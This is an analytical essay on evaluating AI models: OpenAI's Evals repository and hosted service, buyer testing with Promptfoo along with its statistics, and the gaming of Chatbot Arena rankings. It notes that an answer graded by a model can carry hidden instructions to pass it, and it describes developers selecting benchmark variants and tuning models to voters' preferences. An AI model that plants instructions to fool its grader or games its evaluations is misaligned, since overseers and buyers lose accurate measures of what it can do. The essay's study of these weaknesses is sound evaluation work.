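That number is correct in a sense. After *t* seconds the rope is 1 + *t* kilometres long, so the ant covers a fraction 0.00001/(1 + *t*) of it per second. Adding these fractions up over time gives 0.00001 × ln(1 + *t*), which reaches 1 when *t* is about *e*^100,000 seconds. This is 2.8 × 10^43,429 seconds, or 8.9 × 10^43,421 years. But the question contained no request for the length of the crawl and no mention of years, so a model would have failed even if it correctly answered "yes" or gave the correct time in seconds.

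After hbVLMedia revised the tests, the reviewer approved them. OpenAI added them to the repository on 7 June 2023, and the reviewer said GPT-4 access would follow within days. The reward soon lost most of its value because OpenAI made GPT-4 generally available to developers in July.

### Why a collection of failures makes a poor ranking

OpenAI's conditions suited debugging. Fifteen examples of the same mistake are more useful to an engineer than a low average on a mixed benchmark, because they show a pattern to investigate. OpenAI also wanted faults it had some hope of fixing, so it asked for tasks that a model should have been able to do and excluded those beyond language models altogether.

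The same conditions make the collection unsuitable for comparing GPT-4 with other developers' models. Suppose there is one test for each of 100 skills, and GPT-4 and a rival have each mastered 70 of them. Each model scores 100 per cent on the skills it has mastered and 50 per cent on the rest, so both average 85 per cent. If OpenAI keeps only the 30 tests on which GPT-4 does badly, GPT-4 averages 50 per cent on them. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, the rival has mastered about 21 of those 30 skills and still averages about 85 per cent. It appears 35 points better, although the two models are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, which would shrink the gap, but nobody could tell from the scores alone by how much.

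The minimum of 15 examples is also too small for ranking, because at a score of 80 per cent the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Even the decision to accept a test depended heavily on luck. With 15 questions, GPT-4 exceeded 90 per cent only if it got 14 or 15 right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question will get 13 or fewer about 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI would have recorded each of those results as a failure.

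I think mistakes in the answer keys are a more serious problem. A model that answers correctly fails a test whose key is wrong, so choosing tests that GPT-4 fails also favours faulty ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted tests have wrong or ambiguous keys and GPT-4 fails all of them, along with 180 of the 900 sound tests. The share of faulty tests rises from 10 per cent of the submissions to 36 per cent of those GPT-4 fails. Reviewers can catch some, as hbVLMedia's did, but they can't always rely on human answers. According to OpenAI, when Stripe hand-checked GPT-4's summaries of business websites, its staff found cases where the people had been wrong and the model right.

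Publishing the answers made the tests less useful over time. By February 2024, three other GitHub accounts had copied hbVLMedia's contribution into their own repositories, as the licence allowed. Any developer could train on the tests, and OpenAI had expressly kept the right to use them. A later OpenAI model might therefore do well on the collection because it was more capable, OpenAI had fixed the faults, or it had been trained on the answers.

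OpenAI never presented the collection as a neutral ranking. The collection's later introductory page describes the tests as covering "different dimensions of OpenAI models", according to a copy preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### Looking for evidence of fixes

Evals worked well as a way for outsiders to find and report failures, which is the first half of the argument for open testing. OpenAI reported a high volume of submissions, so outsiders were evidently willing to look. Each submission went directly to OpenAI, which could act on it, and included the exact questions and expected answers. Researchers who find flaws in AI products usually have a much harder time reaching the right people.

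There is much less evidence that contributed tests improved OpenAI's models. OpenAI stated on the repository's page that its staff "actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models", but it doesn't seem to have published any case in which a contributed test led to a particular fix, or to have said how many did. Some probably helped, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

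OpenAI was more specific about another group of outsiders. Before releasing GPT-4, it engaged over 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to try to make the model misbehave. It reported that their findings fed into its safety work. For example, it said it had collected extra data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests for help with synthesising dangerous chemicals. This connects the testers' work to a change in training, but doesn't show how much the model improved.

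Higher scores on the contributed tests would not be enough to make the same case for Evals. New models improve at many things for reasons unrelated to any test. Scores would also tend to rise on a second attempt, because OpenAI had accepted some of the tests after a model happened to do badly on the first. A fair check would measure gains on new questions of the same kinds and compare them with gains on equally hard tasks that nobody had contributed.

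Part of that comparison is no longer possible through OpenAI. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired products, records that the company withdrew the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. A researcher would now have to rely on results saved before then.

### The hosted service

OpenAI introduced the hosted Evals service in beta on 1 October 2024 as part of its package for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) explains that customers could save real requests and answers from their products, use them to train the small model, and test the result, all on OpenAI's platform. Customers could also use Evals without training a model.

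OpenAI's guide shows how to test software that sorts IT support tickets into hardware, software and other. The customer uploads tickets that a person has already labelled, such as one about a monitor that won't turn on (hardware) and a request for the best restaurants in Cleveland (other). The customer then writes a prompt, picks a model and sets the grader to check that each answer exactly matches the label. The service runs the prompt on every ticket and reports how many answers passed.

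OpenAI again rewarded people for sharing tests. Customers normally paid the model's standard price to run evals, but until the end of 2024 those who shared their evals with OpenAI got up to seven free runs a week. OpenAI said it would use the shared evals to improve and evaluate future models. Unlike the tests contributed in 2023, which were public, these went only to OpenAI. This probably brought in more realistic tests, because few companies want to publish their customers' questions, but it also kept rivals and independent researchers from learning from them.

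OpenAI later let companies create and run tests from their own programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* noted that companies could also test other developers' models if those models supported OpenAI's format for chat requests.

OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025) describes further additions to Evals: a tool for building sets of test questions, automatic suggestions for better prompts, and grading of an agent's whole sequence of steps. It also reports "major performance gains" among customers using Evals. Customers can make such gains by changing their own prompts and agents, so the gains aren't evidence that OpenAI's underlying models improved.

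The most surprising addition was built-in support for rivals' models. A customer could pick a model from Google or Anthropic, or one hosted by Together or Fireworks, without opening an account with any of them. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* says that OpenAI paid for these runs, up to a monthly limit that depended on the customer's usage tier:

| Usage tier | Monthly limit on free use of other companies' models |
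|---|---|
| 1 | $5 |
| 2 | $25 |
| 3 | $50 |
| 4 | $100 |
| 5 | $200 |

If each answer cost one cent, these limits would cover between 500 and 20,000 answers a month. That is plenty for a company with a few hundred questions of its own, but even $200 would not pay for one run of the large Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI supplied the models through the marketplace OpenRouter and planned to charge OpenRouter's list prices for them eventually. Customers could also connect any other model, including one they ran themselves, by providing its address and a key.

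This made it easier for OpenAI's customers to discover that a competitor suited them better. But tool calls, the requests a model makes to look something up or operate other software, didn't work with external models. A company could compare how well two models sorted tickets, but not how well they ran an agent that had to look up an order and issue a refund, although agents were the reason for the 2025 update. An administrator also had to switch the feature on and accept that data would go to third parties under what OpenAI called "weaker safety guarantees".

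Each customer's results were private, so the service produced no public ranking for developers to compete on, and a small developer whose model did well gained no publicity. OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported how many customers tested rivals' models, or whether any switched.

### The shutdown

On 3 June 2026, less than eight months after adding rivals' models, OpenAI told customers that it was closing the service. Existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the website and API would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI would also remove the graders. OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as a replacement.

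OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. On the same day it announced the end of its system for storing reusable prompts and of Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents that it had launched alongside the new Evals features. In May it had begun to phase out self-service fine-tuning, which let customers train its models further on their own data. Evals had begun as part of a fine-tuning package, so its closure looks more like part of a wider withdrawal of development tools than a judgement that customers no longer needed to test.

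OpenAI plans to withdraw the original versions of GPT-5 and several related models on 11 December 2026, eleven days after Evals is due to close. Companies that rely on these models will have to choose replacements and check that their products still work, which is the task OpenAI recommended Evals for in 2023.

It isn't certain that the shutdown took place by the deadline of 30 November. On 24 November OpenAI's guide still described it as scheduled, and *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) did the same on 1 December. Neither OpenAI nor the press seems to have confirmed it by 5 December.

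Gonzales warns that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed. Many companies automatically test new versions of a product before releasing them. If their software treats a missing result as a pass, it will keep approving untested releases.

Moving the tests elsewhere was also awkward. OpenAI's migration instructions mentioned a button for exporting an eval in a form that Promptfoo could run. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer called cboisen said they couldn't find the button and got only a data file. Another participant, signing as Mark G., explained that one kind of export contained the prompts, models, questions and grading rules needed to repeat a test, while another contained only the results of a finished run. Some types of eval didn't offer the first kind. A company with only the results would have to rebuild the test before it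 could compare a new model's scores with its old ones.

Users of the repository had no such deadline, because the harness and the tests were already on their computers or free to download. To test OpenAI's models, they still need an OpenAI key and have to pay for each run. VIPS's *Capability · Framework — evals*, a reference page on the software, notes that the harness can also test a model running locally. VIPS considers the harness narrower than HELM and OpenCompass but still an easy way to write a test.

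Work on the repository had slowed long before the hosted service closed. By May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, nobody had changed it since the previous December. OpenAI had also stopped accepting tests that needed their own code, and the introductory page directed visitors to the hosted service. The number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the repository still rose, from about 16,000 in May 2025 to 19,800 on 22 November 2026. Star History's *openai/evals* recorded no changes to the code that week.

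## Promptfoo and how companies test models before buying

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing models on a company's own work. OpenAI recommended it to customers of its Evals service, which is closing. Ian Webster started Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading the language-model engineering team at the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Buyers use it to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, and in March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy the company that Webster and Michael D'Angelo had built around it.

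Companies run their own tests partly because public scores are hard to apply. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, from data scientists to policymakers, about how the city chooses language models. Even technically skilled staff found leaderboards confusing, and interviewees struggled to tell what a score would mean for their own project. They also said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model and overlook others that might do the job equally well and suit the city better in other ways.

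The best model also depends on the work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranked models by area of banking and found that the order varied substantially. Open-weight models matched or beat closed ones in several areas. The paper proposes that banks use such rankings to make a shortlist, then test each candidate in the areas where it looks weak. For example, a model that does well on IT management but badly on regulation needs more testing on regulation before a bank buys it.

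### Setting up a comparison

Suppose a software company gets 100,000 support tickets a month and wants a model to send each one to the right team, such as billing or technical support. It has narrowed the choice to models A and B, from different developers.

Staff first draw 400 tickets at random from the past year, remove customers' names and record the correct team for each. It helps if two people label every ticket separately and discuss any disagreements, because a private answer key can contain mistakes just as a public one can.

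Promptfoo's *GPT vs Claude vs Gemini*, a guide to comparing models, advises users to focus on the cases that matter most to them, including unusual ones. This helps find failures, but a sample full of unusual tickets won't show how often a model is right on ordinary ones. The buyer can keep a second, hand-picked set of the tickets it most fears getting wrong, and report the two scores separately.

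Next, staff write the graders. To grade ticket sorting, they need only a rule that compares the model's answer with the team recorded for each ticket, though Promptfoo also supports more complicated graders.

The company then lists the models, the prompt and the tests in one file, and a single command sends every ticket to every model. The company needs an account with each developer. If it already uses A, it has probably spent months adjusting its prompt to suit A, so testing B with the same prompt puts B at a disadvantage. Promptfoo lets users assign a different prompt to each model, and in a fair comparison both prompts get about the same amount of tuning.

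When the run finishes, the company compares the models' accuracy, cost and response time. In Promptfoo's guide, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all solved a handful of riddles, so they tied on accuracy. After seeing these answers, the guide adds a five-second time limit, which Gemini sometimes exceeds, and a penalty for answers longer than 100 characters. Adding requirements at this stage is harmless in a demonstration, but a buyer who did so could unintentionally choose ones that favour a particular model. It is safer to set the limits before the run.

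Finally, the company keeps the file with its product's code and reruns the tests whenever a developer releases or withdraws a model. Promptfoo advises using a dated version of a model where one exists, so the model doesn't change between runs. Even a dated version can give different answers to the same question.

Tests in this form are easy to share, so buyers can test models on subjects they don't know well themselves. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, downloaded a set of questions about American food benefits that a specialist had helped create. Using API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, he ran the questions on several of their models in a few minutes.

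### When a model marks the answers

If the company also wanted the model to write replies to customers, a simple rule would no longer be enough to check its output, so the company would probably use another model to judge the replies. The judge would make mistakes too, so the company would have to test it first.

Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends starting with 30 to 50 varied answers that people have already marked as pass or fail. The user runs the judge model on them and rewrites its instructions until its verdicts match the human labels more than 90 per cent of the time. A second batch, which the user never tunes on, shows whether the instructions also work on new answers. The guide then recommends keeping the judge on the same version and rerunning the second batch every week.

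Promptfoo also recommends asking judges for pass or fail, or at most a three-point scale, because they are less consistent on a scale of one to ten. It warns that judges can favor long or confident answers. An answer can also contain hidden instructions to pass it.

Fifty human-graded examples are enough to identify a bad judge, but too few to confirm that a judge is good. If a judge agrees with people on 45 of the 50, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent. When two models are three points apart, the judge may therefore make many more mistakes than the number of tickets separating them. If it wrongly passes a tenth of bad answers and wrongly fails a tenth of good ones, whichever model wrote them, a true gap of 3 points shrinks to 2.4. If it is more lenient with one model, it can make equally good models appear to differ.

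### Is a three-point lead real?

Suppose model A sends 352 of the 400 tickets to the right team, or 88 per cent, and model B 364, or 91 per cent. The results overlap as follows:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 344 | 8 | 352 |
| A wrong | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

A common way to calculate the uncertainty treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of tickets. The standard error of the difference is then

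√(0.88 × 0.12/400 + 0.91 × 0.09/400) ≈ 0.0217.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so B's 3-point lead could be anything from about −1.2 to 7.2 points. Since the interval includes zero, the company might conclude that it can't tell which model is better.

But both models saw the same tickets. A paired comparison uses this by giving each ticket a score of +1 if only B was right, −1 if only A was right, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong. The average is (20 − 8)/400, which is still 3 points. The variance of these scores is 28/400 − 0.03² = 0.0691, so the standard error is

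√(0.0691/400) ≈ 0.0131.

The interval is now about 0.4 to 5.6 points, and B is probably better.

The paired interval is narrower because both models got the same tickets, including the hard ones. With two separate samples, B might have scored higher just by getting easier tickets, and the first formula allows for that possibility.

McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, uses only the 28 tickets that one model got right and the other got wrong. If A and B were equally good, each of those tickets would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would happen about 3.6 per cent of the time. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) used the test to compare every pair among five language models.

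Pairing saves a lot of labelling. To get an equally narrow interval from separate samples, the company would need about 1,085 tickets for each model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) made a similar calculation for 40 pairs of models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

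*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these question-by-question differences alongside the scores. A company can save Promptfoo's raw results to a file and use a spreadsheet to fill in the table above.

### How the interval can mislead

The calculation assumes that the tickets are independent. Suppose 12 of the 20 tickets that only B got right came from customers reporting the same outage, and A sent them all to billing. Those 12 tickets are evidence of one mistake. If the company counts them once, B leads by only 9 to 8.

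A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating related tickets as a group. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when a test includes repeated answers to the same question. It also notes that scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

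*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the company's paired standard error were 40 per cent too small, the correct interval would run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points, as wide as the one the company got by ignoring the pairing.

Repeating the test helps with only part of the problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation in a model's answers to one question from the variation between questions. Running each ticket five times and averaging the results reduces the first kind of variation. But the company is still testing on the same 400 tickets, and A might have done better on a different 400.

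Comparing more models also makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by chance. Five candidates make ten pairs, so a cautious buyer would want a probability below about 0.5 per cent for any one pair, instead of the usual 5. B's 3.6 per cent would be well above that limit. If the company has only two candidates and has ruled out repeated tickets, I'd treat B's lead as good evidence but not proof.

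### Is the better model worth its price?

Suppose A costs 0.4 cents a ticket and B costs 1.5 cents. For 100,000 tickets a month, B costs $1,100 more and sends about 3,000 more tickets to the right team, with a paired interval of 400 to 5,600. Each extra correct ticket costs about 37 cents, though it could be anywhere from 20 cents to $2.75.

If a misdirected ticket wastes $3 of staff time, B is worth buying anywhere in that range, so the company doesn't need to know B's exact lead. If staff can redirect a ticket with one click, at a cost of 10 cents, A is the better buy even on the most favourable estimate for B.

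Delay matters less here because nobody waiting for an email reply will notice if B takes two seconds longer, though someone in a live chat might.

The company should also read the eight tickets that only A got right. If they are all reports of stolen accounts, the 20 that only B got right may not make up for them.

### What private tickets protect against and what they miss

Private tickets resist contamination because they aren't on the web, where developers could collect them by accident as training data. If B does better on these tickets, it is unlikely to be because B was trained on the answers. Developers also can't test many versions of a model on the tickets and release the one that scores best.

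This protection is incomplete. Promptfoo runs on the user's machine but sends each request straight to the company that provides the model, so the developers of A and B both receive the tickets, though not the correct teams. When a model judges written replies, its developer may also receive the marking instructions, which often contain the right answer. The customer's contract determines whether a developer may train on any of this data.

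The company can also overfit to its own test if staff try 30 prompts on the same 400 tickets and keep the best. They could write the prompts using 200 tickets and save the other 200 for the final comparison. The smaller test would widen the interval. With the same pattern of results on 200 tickets, the interval for B's lead would run from −0.6 to 6.6 points.

Even a random sample can miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously on one ticket in 1,000, a sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of missing the failure. At 100,000 tickets a month, the company would then see it about 100 times in the first month.

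An unrepresentative sample can pick the wrong model altogether. Suppose 40 of the 400 tickets are in Spanish, and the results are:

| | Tickets | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 360 | 315 | 332 |
| Spanish | 40 | 37 | 32 |

The totals are the same as before, but B's lead comes entirely from the English tickets. If the company expands in Latin America and Spanish rises from 10 to more than about 27 per cent of its tickets, A becomes the better choice. The Spanish result is based on only a few tickets and may be due to chance, so labelling more of them is the sensible next step.

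A sample from the past year also contains no questions about next year's products. Before switching, the company could run B alongside A on live tickets for a few weeks without acting on B's answers. That would test B on current work, including problems missing from the sample.

### A free tool with a paid version

Promptfoo gives away its main program and sells extras, a business model called open core. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists all evaluation features and connections to every supported model provider as part of the free version. Companies can pay for shared dashboards, access controls, continuous monitoring, support and the option to run the whole system on their own machines.

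The free version allows up to 10,000 probes a month. A probe is a single request made during red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Promptfoo generates many of these attacks with models on its own servers, which costs it money. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Promptfoo finds customers mainly through the free version. Developers try it on their own work, and some of their employers later need the paid features.

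This gives Promptfoo a commercial reason to keep its evaluation tools open and useful with every developer's models. Before the sale, it had no models of its own to promote.

Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the free program, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, relied on it. That is more than 125 companies, though a company counts even if only one of its teams used the program. The Next Web reports that just over 30 of the Fortune 500 were running the paid platform in July 2025, so many of the other companies that relied on it probably used the free version.

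Promptfoo had 23 employees. It had raised about $23 million and was reportedly worth $86 million after its July 2025 funding round, according to SecurityWeek.

### The sale to OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 9 March without giving a price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want AI agents to do office work. These agents can read internal data and operate other software, so customers want to test them for leaks and unauthorised actions before deploying them.

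OpenAI said it would continue to develop the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would keep supporting models from many developers. D'Angelo, posting as dangelosaurus on the discussion site Hacker News, added that the code would stay public under its existing MIT licence and that the team would still review outsiders' changes and publish new versions.

The deal almost certainly closed, apparently within a week or so, although neither company seems to have published a separate notice of completion. A notice in Promptfoo's repository, dated 16 March 2026, announced that the company had joined OpenAI, and a later version describes it as ["now part of OpenAI"].

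So far the main promises have held. Ecosyste.ms recorded a new release under the MIT licence on 28 May, and copies of the repository show about 500 more changes in August than in April. Cankurt's product profile *Promptfoo*, updated in November, still lists a free core that works with models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI.

The end of hosted Evals gave Promptfoo another group of likely users, but their old and new results can be hard to compare after the move. OpenAI warns that text-similarity scores may differ in Promptfoo. It also tells customers to check any grader they rebuild, especially one that uses a model, before relying on it to detect a regression.

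### Can buyers still trust it?

After the sale, a Hacker News user called riteshkew1001 worried that OpenAI would build security testing so deeply into its own models that teams using Claude, Gemini or local models would "lose their independent testing tool". TinyFish, an AI company, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI had not announced a formal separation between the open project and its commercial platform.

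The usual reply is that the code is public, so if OpenAI secretly gave its own models an advantage, users could find the change, remove it or go back to an older copy. This is convincing for a simple test like the one with 400 tickets, because the grader compares two team names and anyone can check a sample by hand. The company running the test also owns the most valuable part, its labelled tickets, and a programmer could write a basic replacement for the rest of the harness fairly quickly.

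Being able to read Promptfoo's code is less reassuring when a model judges the answers, because the code doesn't show why the judge preferred one answer to another. Promptfoo warns in its guide to judges that GPT models tend to prefer GPT outputs, and advises using a different model as the judge than the one being tested.

Suppose A and B each write 352 good replies and 48 bad ones. B comes from the same developer as the judge, which passes 12 of B's bad replies and none of A's. A would score 352 and B 364, as in the ticket example, although the models are equally good. The paired comparison would again give B a clear lead, because it accounts for luck in the sample but not for bias in the judge.

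The choice of judge therefore matters. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* explains that the default judge depends on which developers' accounts the user has set up. A buyer comparing several developers' models has several accounts, so the judge may come from one of the competing developers. The built-in OpenAI judge is GPT-6 Sol. To check agents' work, Promptfoo uses OpenAI's Codex by default but also accepts others, including Anthropic's.

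Users can override any of these defaults, and OpenAI influenced the tool before buying it. When TinyFish wrote about the sale, Promptfoo's default judge for red teaming already ran on GPT-5. Two of its scoring methods still use grading instructions from OpenAI's public Evals repository. The defaults therefore aren't evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool in its own favor since the purchase. Still, because of these defaults, a buyer should choose the judge deliberately, then have people grade a sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them.

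Copying the code helps least with red teaming, because part of that service isn't in the repository. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, many kinds of attack, including tests for bias and for problems specific to medicine or finance, need models that run only on Promptfoo's servers. Those servers also do the grading by default for users without an OpenAI key or login, so the tested system's answers go to a company that OpenAI now owns. These users can choose another grader, and the paid version that runs on a customer's own machines keeps everything in-house.

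Keeping a copy up to date is also a lot of work, because developers release models constantly and someone has to write and fix the connections to them. TinyFish points out that a rival project could copy the code but would struggle to attract the original's 248 contributors and its large corporate users. The owner of an open tool can also stop developing it while the code remains freely available, as OpenAI's Evals repository shows.

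OpenAI also has reasons not to interfere. The Next Web reports that Promptfoo's website lists teams at Anthropic and Google as users, and they would be well placed to notice unfair treatment of their models. Sacra thinks companies that use several developers' models may prefer a testing firm with no conflict of interest, even if Promptfoo continues to work equally well with all those models.

I think a company can safely use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with others if it grades answers with simple rules or checks a judge model's grades against people's. I would be more hesitant to base a purchase on the hosted red-team tests, since their attacks and some of their grading are much harder for outsiders to examine.

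### Do companies buy what their tests recommend?

Nobody seems to have measured how often a company's own tests change which model it buys. The number of Promptfoo users doesn't show this, because people also use the tool to improve prompts, look for security holes and check new versions of a model they have already chosen.

Companies can also respond to a poor result by changing the prompt, which often fixes the failure and is much quicker than moving to another supplier. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, worked this way, writing prompts for existing models and building products around them. When a prompt change fixes the failure, the product improves, but the model's developer loses no business and may never hear about the problem.

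Test results are also only one consideration in choosing a model. In Amsterdam, engineers, product owners and policymakers could all have a say, depending on the project, and some teams wanted more political guidance on sensitive projects. A three-point lead on a set of tickets might not count for much in these decisions, and perhaps it shouldn't if the other model is better on privacy or cost.

The move towards open models on OpenRouter during 2026 shows that some buyers switch readily. They may have run careful tests first or just noticed the lower prices. A better study would record each company's expected choice before testing, its test results and the model it was using six months later.

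Promptfoo's *Telemetry* says that the program reports which commands people run and what types of grader they use, unless they switch this off. It doesn't report their test cases or the models' answers, so these usage statistics don't show OpenAI which model did best.

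## Chatbot Arena and the gaming of a public ranking

Chatbot Arena lets the public ask the questions and judge the answers, and it publishes a ranking, whereas Promptfoo's users write their own tests and usually keep the results private. Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities, working together as LMSYS, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. In April 2025, Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that its scores were influencing billions of dollars of investment.

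A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena has no answer key that could contain mistakes or leak into training data, and visitors bring new questions every day. But the votes measure which answer people prefer, and a developer can study those preferences much as it can study a fixed test.

### From votes to a ranking

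Ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from paired contests. It gives each model *i* a strength *β*ᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers model *i* to model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)).

Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, with scores *R*, the formula becomes

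P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

Suppose model A has a score of 1300 and model B has 1200. Voters should prefer A with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 per cent, so a model with a 100-point lead still loses more than a third of the time. If model C has 1100, B should also beat C 64 per cent of the time. The formula predicts that A would beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two, because the odds multiply. A 64 per cent chance is odds of 1.78 to 1, and 1.78 × 1.78 gives odds of about 3.16 to 1.

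The scores are less exact than they look. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. After 1,000 votes, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so its score has a standard error of about 11 points and a 95 per cent margin of error of about 22 points either way. After 3,000 votes, the margin is about 12 points. These figures ignore ties and assume that the opponents' scores are already well established. Arena now uses the margins of all the models to calculate a range of possible ranks, which it shows next to each model's position.

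### Private tests before release

Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. In 2024 researchers at Cohere, which develops both open-weight and commercial models, noticed that Arena seemed to show their Aya Expanse model less often than its closed rivals. When they asked the organisers about it, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants of a model at once.

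They published their investigation as *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, as the paper discloses. They combined records of about 2 million battles, Arena's word for single comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The published records left out private models, so from January to March 2025 they also ran a program that entered 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. To avoid affecting the ranking, the program voted only for ties. Arena also normally discards battles in which a model reveals its identity.

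The researchers traced 27 private models to Meta, all in March, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from university labs. The counts depend on the models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Meta was also preparing to release its Llama 4 models during this period, so a different company might have had the most private models in other months.

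Developers saw the private scores and could choose which variant to release and have ranked. The Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, kept every submitted model's score public.

### How much does choosing the best of 27 help?

Suppose a developer tests *N* variants with the same true score *μ*. Each observed score is *μ* + *σZ*, where *σ* is the standard error and *Z* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer publishes only the highest score.

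The probability that one draw is below *x* is Φ(*x*). If the draws are independent, all *N* are below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^*N*. For 27 variants, this probability reaches one half when *x* is about 1.95, and the highest draw averages about 2.0. The published score is therefore about two standard errors too high on average, even though every vote was honest.

With the standard errors from the previous calculation, the average inflation is:

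| Equally good variants | Inflation in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The inflation can be smaller when the variants are similar, because choosing the best one exploits only the errors they don't share. If the errors of every two variants have a correlation of *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Errors would be highly correlated if similar variants answered the same prompts for the same voters. On Arena, similar variants mostly get different prompts and voters, so their errors can still be largely independent.

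The Cohere researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose the higher score still benefits from the noise.

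Further testing gradually removes the advantage, because early luck doesn't make voters more likely to choose a variant later. If Arena adds 3,000 fresh votes to the first 1,000, the average inflation for the best of 27 variants falls from 22 points to about 5.5. If it scores the model only on fresh votes, the inflation disappears.

Most real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 8. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²) = 17, and the top variant of 27 will score about 34 points above average. About 26 points of that lead come from higher quality and 8 from luck. The Cohere researchers submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

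This distinction is central to the dispute over the study's simulation. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The Arena team's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck, and that the result depends on how widely the researchers let the scores vary. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the error left after 3,000 votes. In LMArena's simulation, luck added only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

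LMArena is probably right that luck adds little once a model has enough votes, although 11 points can still move a model up a few places where scores are close. LMArena regards the rest of the gain as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. That is true only if the version Arena's voters like best is also the best for its eventual users.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

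Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the same as the public release. The public model gave plainer, shorter answers, without the experimental version's many emojis.

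Arena's organisers published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to add the public version to the ranking and to tighten their rules.

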